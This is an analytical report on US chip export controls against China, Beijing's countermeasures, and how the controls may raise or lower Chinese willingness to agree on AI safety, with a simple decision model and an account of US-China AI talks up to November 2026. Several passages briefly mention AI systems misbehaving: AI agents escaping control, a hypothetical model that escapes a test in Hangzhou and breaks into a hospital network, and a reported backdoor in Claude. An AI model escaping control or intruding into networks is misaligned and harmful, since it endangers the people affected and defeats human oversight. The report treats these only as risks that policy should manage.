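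The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of chips being diverted. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the sale. A separate change makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. BIS also formally withdrew the diffusion rule.

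BIS released the text of the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, incorrectly reported for the Associated Press that it took effect immediately on release. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too soon to measure the rule's effect.

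The rule's strictness will depend on which licences BIS grants. BIS will review applications case by case and has not said that it will refuse them. It also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos on social media. The exemption will help companies like ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and regulators may find it hard to check whether chips rented for recommending videos are also used to train models.

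The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, so his department is asking Beijing to cooperate on AI risk while restricting China's access to chips.

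### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Chinese companies get computing power by buying foreign chips legally, buying smuggled chips, renting capacity abroad and using Chinese chips. Two of these four sources are partly hidden, so no estimate of the controls' effect can be very precise.

Legal sales were large for years. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China, including Hong Kong, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, more than two years after the first controls. Even so, China had far less AI computing power than the United States. The research group Epoch AI surveyed large AI computing clusters in early 2025 and attributed about 75% of their total performance to the United States and 15% to China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have good reasons to keep theirs secret, so China's true share may have been higher. American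 companies also spend much more on data centres than Chinese ones do, so the controls explain only part of the difference.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that smuggling could be anything from negligible to one of China's main sources of advanced chips. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban.

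It can be hard to tell chip smuggling from the legal renting of computing power. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented computing power to Chinese customers. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. Investigators suspect that some of the chips went on to China. Tang reports that the American, Singaporean and Malaysian governments have investigated. No court has established how many chips were diverted, if any.

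Major Chinese companies openly rent computing capacity abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Nvidia had begun to discourage this business before the November 2026 rule. It reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This limit would still let a large provider rent a lot of capacity to Chinese customers.

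Estimates of domestic production conflict too. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. Domestic production is hard to estimate partly because Huawei had a stock of processor dies made in Taiwan, which it had obtained through intermediaries despite the controls, so its sales could exceed what Chinese factories could produce.

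Chip counts also overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's chips are weaker. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's total output would amount to about 5% of Nvidia's in computing power in 2025 and 4% in 2026. He favours maximum pressure on Beijing and was arguing for keeping the controls, but a falling share is plausible, because Huawei can increase production quickly and still fall further behind if Nvidia increases its own faster.

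The effect on models is much smaller than these figures might suggest. Williams and Badgi put the American lead at "mere months" in CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, published after the May 2026 summit. That October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of a leading Anthropic model on one test of coding agents. The controls may still have worked, because Chinese developers might have been level or ahead with more chips. These developers have also found ways to need fewer chips. They write more efficient software, and American companies accuse them of "distillation", training a model on a stronger model's answers.

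The shortage seems to limit how many experiments companies can run and how many users they can serve. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Beijing's decision in July 2026 to start letting companies buy some H200s is better evidence than an executive's complaint. The purchases were meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips, so it would probably not have allowed the purchases if those chips had been sufficient.

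By then, though, the shortage was partly China's own doing. Washington had been willing to license H200s since January.

### Minerals, purchases and substitutes

China has retaliated by restricting exports of materials that other countries depend on it to supply. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which are used in some chips. China began requiring export licences for those two metals in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on tools and memory, China banned their sale to the United States.

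China imposed rare earth controls in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, not chip rules. The controls halted some car production within weeks and showed Beijing how much leverage it had. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal to restore rare earth supplies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to the same deal.

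The clearest exchange came that autumn. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its company blacklists to any firm at least half owned by listed companies and so restricted thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much broader controls, which covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, each side suspended its measure for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set its suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. Chinese officials had probably prepared their controls before the Affiliates Rule, because the controls were too elaborate to draft in ten days. But Beijing chose to use them after the blacklist expanded, and it got the expansion suspended.

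China also responded by refusing chips. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged companies from ordering it, and in September the CAC told them to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Financial Times. Market regulators also found in a preliminary ruling that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law. Officials had reasons to worry about security, since some American legislators wanted Nvidia to build location tracking into its chips, but the timing also helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain customers.

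The same thing happened with the H200. According to reports, the US Commerce Department had issued licences by May 2026, five months after Trump's announcement, but no H200s had reached China. CSIS attributed this to Chinese restrictions on purchases.

Beijing slightly relaxed its limits on buying Nvidia's H200 chips in the summer of 2026. Companies could apply to buy them if they said how many they wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. Washington had allowed each of them up to 100,000, according to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a Hong Kong newspaper's summary of a Financial Times report. Purchases needed approval from the NDRC,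 China's economic planning agency.

Regulators also told companies that they could ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. Beijing preferred to keep the chips outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers, 信報財經新聞 reports. But Hong Kong has too few data centres, and perhaps too little electricity, for large numbers of them. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in the city because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those chips had already passed the American controls, since American law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

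On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. At a rough price of around $25,000 per chip, that would be nearly 100,000 chips. Most of the chips in Hong Kong must therefore have been sold in another period or still have belonged to Nvidia or its partners. Kress did not explain the halt. Beijing's limits are an obvious possible reason, since so many chips were already waiting, but American scrutiny of Nvidia's business in Asia was also intense that week. The available evidence does not establish that the halt reflects a new Chinese refusal or a new American restriction.

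Meanwhile China has been paying for domestic substitutes. On top of the national semiconductor fund, local governments have offered cheaper electricity to data centres that use Chinese chips. In late 2025 officials reportedly ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and told chipmakers that were adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Foreign tools are generally better, and Chinese factories can still legally buy many of them, so Beijing was apparently willing to accept worse factories for a while in order to depend less on foreign suppliers.

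### Which controls Beijing wants lifted

Chinese officials complain about American technology restrictions in general, but their conduct suggests that they want relief from some much more than others.

Chinese officials have shown limited interest in Nvidia's older chips. They have left 600,000 H200s in a warehouse, which they would not do if they were desperate for them. Chinese companies want the chips more because they have customers to serve, which is why Beijing lets some through. Officials may also be exaggerating their indifference. If Washington believes that China doesn't need H200s, it can't ask for much in return for them, and it might offer Blackwell chips instead. Beijing has not been offered Blackwells on similar terms, so the H200 episode doesn't show whether it would refuse them.

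Chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory are probably worth more to Beijing than Nvidia's chips, because they would help Huawei make more chips, whereas imported Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's. In August 2025, the same month that Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20, the Financial Times reported that they had asked for easier access to this memory as part of a trade deal. The request fits a government that wants to make its own chips and is short of parts. The requirement to buy Chinese tools suggests that Beijing values imported tools less, though it may only mean that officials don't trust Washington to keep supplies open.

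The strongest evidence concerns US company blacklists, because Beijing suspended its new rare earth controls for at least a year in exchange for a suspension of the blacklists' expansion. However, it had introduced those controls only weeks earlier, so it gave up fairly little. The deal also left the existing Entity List in place.

The remote access rule may matter more to Beijing than the H200 did. Chinese developers could rent the newest American chips abroad, including Blackwells, which left room in mainland data centres for Huawei's chips, as officials wanted. If BIS refuses most licences after February 2027, those developers will have to train more of their models at home, where chips are scarcer. That would put more pressure on officials to let in H200s, but it would also bring Huawei more customers.

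An American offer to sell more H200s would therefore probably get little from Beijing in return. An offer of chipmaking tools and memory would be more attractive, but it would also do the most to help China escape the controls permanently.

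## How export controls could raise or lower willingness to cooperate

Export controls give Washington something to trade, but they may also affect whether Beijing wants a safety agreement at all. They can change how much Chinese officials trust American proposals, how much China would lose by slowing AI development, and how dangerous American AI seems to them. Some of these effects would make an agreement more likely and others less likely, and they can occur at the same time. People who agree on all the facts about chips can therefore still disagree about how the controls affect cooperation.

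*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which a country's effort to protect its own position can provoke a response that leaves both sides worse off. Analysts of US-China relations have described five ways chip controls could worsen or ease this dilemma.

### Suspicion

People who want to slow AI down often propose limits on compute, because inspectors can count chips. Export controls also limit compute, but only for China and a few other countries. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably suspect that an American proposal to cap training runs is also aimed at China.

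In August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, called American talk of "control" an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies" (Deccan Chronicle, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*). Chinese officials have watched Washington justify blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, and Thorbecke thinks they fear it will use AI safety the same way (*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026).

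In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. But Xiao also lists many recent irritants, including American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, the dispute over distillation, and a Chinese database's report of a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. If chip controls are only one of many causes of distrust, lifting them might not restore much trust.

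Many people also deny that cooperation needs trust. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says cooperation requires "mutual self-interest". An article on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, says strategic trust in AI is unrealistic but limited technical cooperation is feasible. Sheehan (2026), *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay in favour of the controls, points out that some efforts to engage China on safety frameworks succeeded while the controls were in force.

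This objection is stronger for small measures than for limits on development. If two governments exchange testing methods or set up a hotline, neither loses much if the other turns out to be insincere. But a country that slows development because of a false promise may never catch up. Suspicion is therefore most damaging to the agreements that would do the most to reduce extreme risk.

### Position

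A government that is behind in AI has a reason to refuse limits even if it fully accepts the case for safety, since a freeze would keep it behind. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place.

McGuire, who once worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, sees the same attitude in Chinese military thinking. Leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation in Beijing in which the American writer mentioned how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination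 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

If export controls keep China behind, it has more to lose from a freeze, which would preserve a wider gap. However, a limit on the most advanced AI affects the leader first, and a country with little hope of catching up gives up little by agreeing not to try. McGuire himself expects that if the American lead were wide and growing, Beijing would probably welcome negotiations that imposed even modest limits on American capabilities.

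These arguments suggest that China is least likely to accept a freeze when it is close behind and expects to catch up. That roughly describes its situation in 2026, when McGuire put the gap at eight months. China's willingness would also depend on the kind of limit. A pause by both countries would keep the gap as it is, while a shared ceiling on capability would let the country behind catch up before it had to stop. Chinese negotiators who cared mainly about China's position relative to the US would reject the pause but might accept the ceiling.

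### Self-reliance

Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which reduces what it needs from Washington. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) argues that the controls often unintentionally boost Chinese self-reliance and research. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, says in its note *Back to the Future* that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" the drive for self-reliance.

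In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that Chinese authorities see American chips as a vulnerability that Washington could exploit at any time. They would rather accept weaker chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. This would explain why they turned away H20s and H200s that Washington was willing to allow. The terms of sale can make looser export controls even less attractive to them. Fudan University reports that the American requirement to send H200s through the United States for testing increased Chinese worries about tampering and backdoors.

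But Beijing wanted its own chips long before the October 2022 controls. It set up its national semiconductor fund in 2014, so the controls can only have added to an existing policy, and lifting them would not end it. Chinese companies are also still far from self-sufficient in chips. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms.

The faster Chinese chip production grows, the sooner relief from US export controls loses its value to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington enforces strict controls, Rhodium expects the American advantage in 2030 to be 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent American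 chips through large American cloud companies, the ratios are 5 to 1 and 3 to 1. Because relief would make fairly little difference to China if its own production succeeded, an American government that wanted to trade chips for something would do better to trade them early, unless it expected Chinese production to fail.

### Slack

The slack argument begins with the claim that export controls could make the United States more willing to slow down by giving it a lead over China. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone. With a two-year lead, he suggested, the United States might spend six months of it making its own systems safe. He added that this might be futile.

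Amodei (2026) laid out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would finally try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. Rhodium applies this to chips, reasoning that on this view the United States can accept slowing its own development only if something slows China at the same time.

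McGuire estimates that much tighter controls could increase the American lead in AI from eight months to between 18 and 24 months. He argues that Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a profound threat to their security and want to limit it. They would also be more likely to keep an agreement, because they would fear that superior American models could detect cheating.

A large lead only helps if Washington uses some of it for safety, which it is not obliged to do. In December, Amodei opposed a pause without China. This doesn't refute his earlier argument, because the current lead is months, not years, but nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. The lead may also be temporary. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* concludes that the controls have slowed China's progress but are "only postponing the inevitable".

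The Chinese half of the argument is weaker. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. China might negotiate, but a frightened government might instead spend more on AI, steal more technology or cut its own safety testing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might tolerate even a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. China's state security minister responded to Anthropic's Mythos by calling for stronger AI security, not for limits on either country's models.

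### Leverage

Having export controls lets the United States offer to relax them in exchange for cooperation. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact, according to the news site Domino Theory. Goldstein and Salib want Washington to be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get an agreement that binds both countries.

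Promises of chip relief and threats of tighter controls work only if Beijing believes them. China would make a safety commitment in exchange for relief only if it expected the relief to last. Likewise, a threat gives Chinese officials no reason to agree if they think the controls will tighten whatever they do. McGuire also favours pressure, but he wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so under his plan China could not win relief by making concessions. He relies on fear of American AI to bring Beijing to an agreement, rather than on a bargain as Goldstein and Salib do.

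Washington's recent record makes such bargains harder. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls US policy "inconsistent and mercurial". The London think tank's earlier paper, *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025), warned that taking a share of chip revenue in return for licences could damage American credibility and leverage. *A Strategy of Extraction*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes the administration as "erratic" and "deal-driven". Even if Washington is willing to make a deal, its reversals on the H20 mean that a Chinese official would have to wonder how long the next concession would last.

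China also has leverage. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* says China has reduced its dependence on the American market and shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. Beijing may therefore be able to get relief from US export controls without offering anything on safety, as it did when it suspended its rare earth controls in return for a suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Some analysts object in principle to trading export control relief for cooperation on safety. Brookings, for example, argues that talks on AI risk should not be a negotiation over concessions, and that any talks on export controls should be separate.

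### How to tell the effects apart

Each effect would leave different signs in Chinese and American behaviour.

| Effect | What one would expect to see if it is important |
|---|---|
| Suspicion | Chinese officials reject a measure from Washington but accept the same measure from the UN or from Chinese scientists. They become less cooperative after any new control, even one that barely affects supply. |
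| Position | They refuse freezes but accept common ceilings. Their interest in limits grows as Chinese models draw level. |
| Self-reliance | They offer less each year for the same American chips, and keep supporting Chinese ones when better foreign chips are available. |
| Slack | Washington adopts binding safety limits as its lead grows. Beijing begins to ask for limits on American models and offers something in return. |
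| Leverage | Beijing names the relief it wants, makes a safety commitment in exchange, and suspends the commitment if Washington withdraws the relief. |

Much of the evidence fits more than one row. A Chinese diplomat who complains about chips at a safety meeting may distrust American motives or be asking for a concession. Beijing's refusal of H200s is just as ambiguous. Xiaomeng Lu observes that Xi gave safety more space as Chinese models approached the frontier. This fits the position argument, but models with worrying new abilities appeared in the same period and could also explain the change.

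### A simple decision rule

A rough formula makes the effects easier to compare. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose Beijing agrees to limit AI development if

r × L × q − C + T > 0

Here r is how much Chinese leaders believe the agreement would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, and q is the probability they assign to the United States keeping its word. L is the loss a catastrophe would cause, C is the value of the development China would forgo, and T is the value of any side payment, such as relief from chip controls. L, C and T are in the same arbitrary unit.

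Suppose Chinese leaders think an agreement would cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point (r = 0.01), and that L = 1,000, q = 0.6, C = 5 and T = 0. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 6. Subtracting 5 for forgone development leaves 1, so Beijing agrees. The table changes r, q and T and keeps L and C the same.

| Case | r | q | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0 | +1 |
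| Controls reduce trust | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| Controls reduce trust, but the US offers relief worth 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Beijing sees little risk | 0.002 | 0.6 | 0 | −3.8 |
| Beijing sees little risk but trusts the US completely | 0.002 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Beijing sees a large risk and distrusts the US | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 | +3 |

If controls lower q from 0.6 to 0.4, Beijing refuses the agreement, but any payment worth more than 1 restores it. If Chinese leaders think the agreement would cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, however, they refuse even when they trust Washington completely. China declines in both cases, so an observer might blame the controls each time. In the second case, lifting the controls would not change China's decision unless China valued the relief itself enough to agree.

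Evidence about belief about risk is therefore little help in estimating the effect of controls, and vice versa. With these numbers, the fall in trust changes Beijing's decision only if r is between about 0.8 and 1.25 percentage points. Beijing refuses at any lower r and agrees at any higher r, with or without the fall in trust.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a much more careful model. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low enough, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not, where equilibrium means that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. If the danger is high enough, the reverse is true. In between, both racing and restraint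 are possible, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

The five effects enter the rule in different places:

- Suspicion lowers q, and could also lower r if officials decide that talk of catastrophe is a pretext.
- A fear of staying second raises C.
- Self-reliance reduces what chip relief is worth, and so reduces T.
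- A frightening American lead could raise r, if the agreement would restrain American systems.
- Leverage is the power to offer T at all.

Controls can thus let Washington offer relief in exchange for an agreement, but they also reduce the trust that makes an agreement attractive. In the example, the loss of trust lowers the agreement's value to China by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2. The controls make agreement easier overall only if the relief is worth more than 2 to China, or if granting it also restores some trust. When r is 0.002, the same loss of trust lowers the agreement's value by only 0.4. Controls therefore harm the chances of agreement least when Chinese leaders doubt the danger, but then relief has to provide nearly all the incentive to sign. A government that signed only for relief would have little reason of its own to comply afterwards.

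The rule also overstates the value of chip relief by treating T as certain, when relief is another American promise that could be broken. If Chinese leaders give it the same 0.4 chance of lasting, relief has to be worth more than 2.5, instead of 1, to bring them back to agreement. A reputation for reversing chip policy therefore lowers the value of both the agreement and the relief offered to secure it.

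### What the rule leaves out

Governments often care more about how their AI compares with a rival's than about how capable it is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by subtracting a multiple of the rival's capability from a country's own. In this model, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both countries keep racing and do as little safety work as they can. In the decision rule, C counts only what China gives up. If the United States slowed down equally, China's relative position might not suffer at all and its true loss would be less than 5, but the loss could be greater than 5 if the agreement slowed China more.

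Some models of racing cannot be used to answer this question. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, but export controls are meant to make the players unequal.

Verification is another omission. In Gan's model, two countries pause, but each could secretly resume. Each joins only if its gain from cooperating exceeds its monitoring costs, and the less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs. The follower starts six months behind and learns much of what it knows from the leader. At first, it would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because compute keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs outweigh the gains from cooperating after about 19 months.

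In this model, keeping China short of chips could make an agreement easier to police. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement is impossible at the same monitoring cost. But further restrictions would help only modestly. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which Gan uses as a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, adds only 1.3 months to the catch-up time, compared with 2.9 months from halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread.

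Controls could also reduce what China expects to win if there is no agreement. In Gan's model, a pause preserves the balance of power that a race would have produced, so a follower that expects to do badly in the race also gains less from the pause. If the leader expects 60% of strategic control instead of 50%, the agreement lasts about 3 months instead of 19. This effect is a formal version of the position argument, and it can outweigh the benefit of having more time to respond. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the directions of these effects are more informative than the timing.

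The rule also assumes that Beijing has one set of values. The commerce ministry may care most about T, the CAC about control at home, and the NDRC about C. Huawei would lose customers if Washington relaxed the controls on Nvidia, so a concession to China as a whole would hurt one of its most important companies. An offer can be good for the country and still fail because the officials who would have to approve it are responsible for the chip industry.

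Chinese leaders might value an agreement for the prestige of signing as equals of the United States, even if it did little to reduce AI risk. After a new round of export controls, they might refuse the same terms because signing would look like surrender.

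## What happened in US-China talks when controls tightened or loosened

The United States tightened its chip controls on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi went ahead with the meeting and asked for more coordination on AI risk, even though the new controls may have made an agreement on AI look like surrender. The two governments have described the results so differently that it is hard to say what they agreed. By the time of the meeting, their officials had been discussing AI on and off for two and a half years.

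### Geneva and Lima, 2024

According to the American account in ChinaTalk, Chinese officials at first refused to discuss AI risk with the Biden administration, partly because the export controls had angered them. But on 15 November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They did so even though BIS had tightened its chip thresholds four weeks earlier and China had responded within days by restricting exports of graphite, which battery makers need.

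The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese. The Americans had sent technical experts and said beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese diplomats pressed them to ease the controls.

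After the talks, the two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint statement, and announced no agreement on AI risk. The White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI, and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology.

The Chinese delegation could have cited two new US measures as reasons to skip the talks. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had revoked some companies' licences to supply chips to Huawei, and on the day of the talks Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. But attending also gave the delegation a chance to complain about the controls in person, so its attendance is weak evidence of how worried it was about AI.

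In July 2024, Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It has not publicly suspended AI talks over chip controls. The comparison is imperfect, because Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than chips do, but it suggests that Chinese officials don't regard a new export rule as a reason to stop talking.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which makes it the clearest understanding on AI that they have reached. At the same meeting Xi criticised the "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for its technology controls, but he did not make the commitment conditional on changes to them.

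When BIS restricted chipmaking tools and memory sixteen days later, China retaliated in trade but did not withdraw the nuclear commitment.

### The gap, and Beijing in May 2026

In August 2024, the two governments agreed to hold a second round of the Geneva talks at a suitable time. That round did not happen before Biden left office, and the governments reached no agreement on AI risk in 2025 either. They spent much of that year fighting over tariffs and rare earths, so Chinese anger about chips can't be the whole explanation. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi mentioned AI as one possible area of cooperation, but their deal covered minerals, tariffs and company blacklists.

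Trump and Xi returned to the subject of AI in Beijing in May 2026. They discussed guardrails but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). US officials said that chip controls were not discussed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was at the summit. It therefore seems likely that somebody discussed chips in Beijing that week, even if the presidents didn't.

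The Beijing summit came four months after Washington loosened its policy on the H200. China was still keeping the chips out when the leaders met, so Chinese officials are unlikely to have valued the concession much. This weakens the argument an advocate of easing the controls could make, that the concession helped bring China back to discussing AI risk.

Washington's interest in safety talks was also limited. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would soon lead the American side, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was that China would get ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

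### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 7 September the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in contact about AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). Less than two weeks later, Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. They discussed AI, tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce, according to Global Times.

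Bessent said afterwards that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. The two sides had agreed on a formal channel with an emergency line and wanted a common understanding of major risks such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

Trump then seemed to rule out any progress. On 24 September, the day of the White House summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg. Xi did not seem to agree. He urged safeguards at the summit to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

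By the end of the visit, the two governments had nevertheless agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). Trump's statement is compatible with this agreement if "guardrails" means limits on what companies may build, since neither the dialogue nor the channel sets such limits.

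Both countries announced the agreement alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. Neither the Chinese announcement nor the reports of the White House fact sheet mention any easing of chip controls.

Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI through the dialogue and other channels. But when a reporter asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, Guo said the UN should remain the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China had said the same in Geneva.

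### The incident channel

The channel is meant to let each government warn the other directly when it knows that an AI system has caused or threatens serious harm across borders. Some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The two governments announced it before settling how it would work. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. A week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the American plan as a proposal.

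By mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. Suppose a model escaped from a test in Hangzhou and broke into an American hospital's network. Chinese officials might think the accident too small to report, while American officials might conclude that the Chinese state was behind it.

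According to the White House, the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", and the channel is for "SI incidents", but Chinese statements still refer to artificial intelligence. The difference is harmless if it only reflects Trump's taste in words. It would matter if American officials thought the channel excluded accidents involving ordinary models and Chinese officials thought it included them.

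Both sides described what they wanted from the November round, and their lists overlap only in part. On the Chinese side the most detailed is Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the state broadcaster's social media account, which had spoken to someone involved in the negotiations. That person said time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The post then suggested three:

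- a common way to classify and grade AI risks, including a definition of "major risk"
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if a government fails to report one
- a wider discussion in which China takes a full part and other countries are heard

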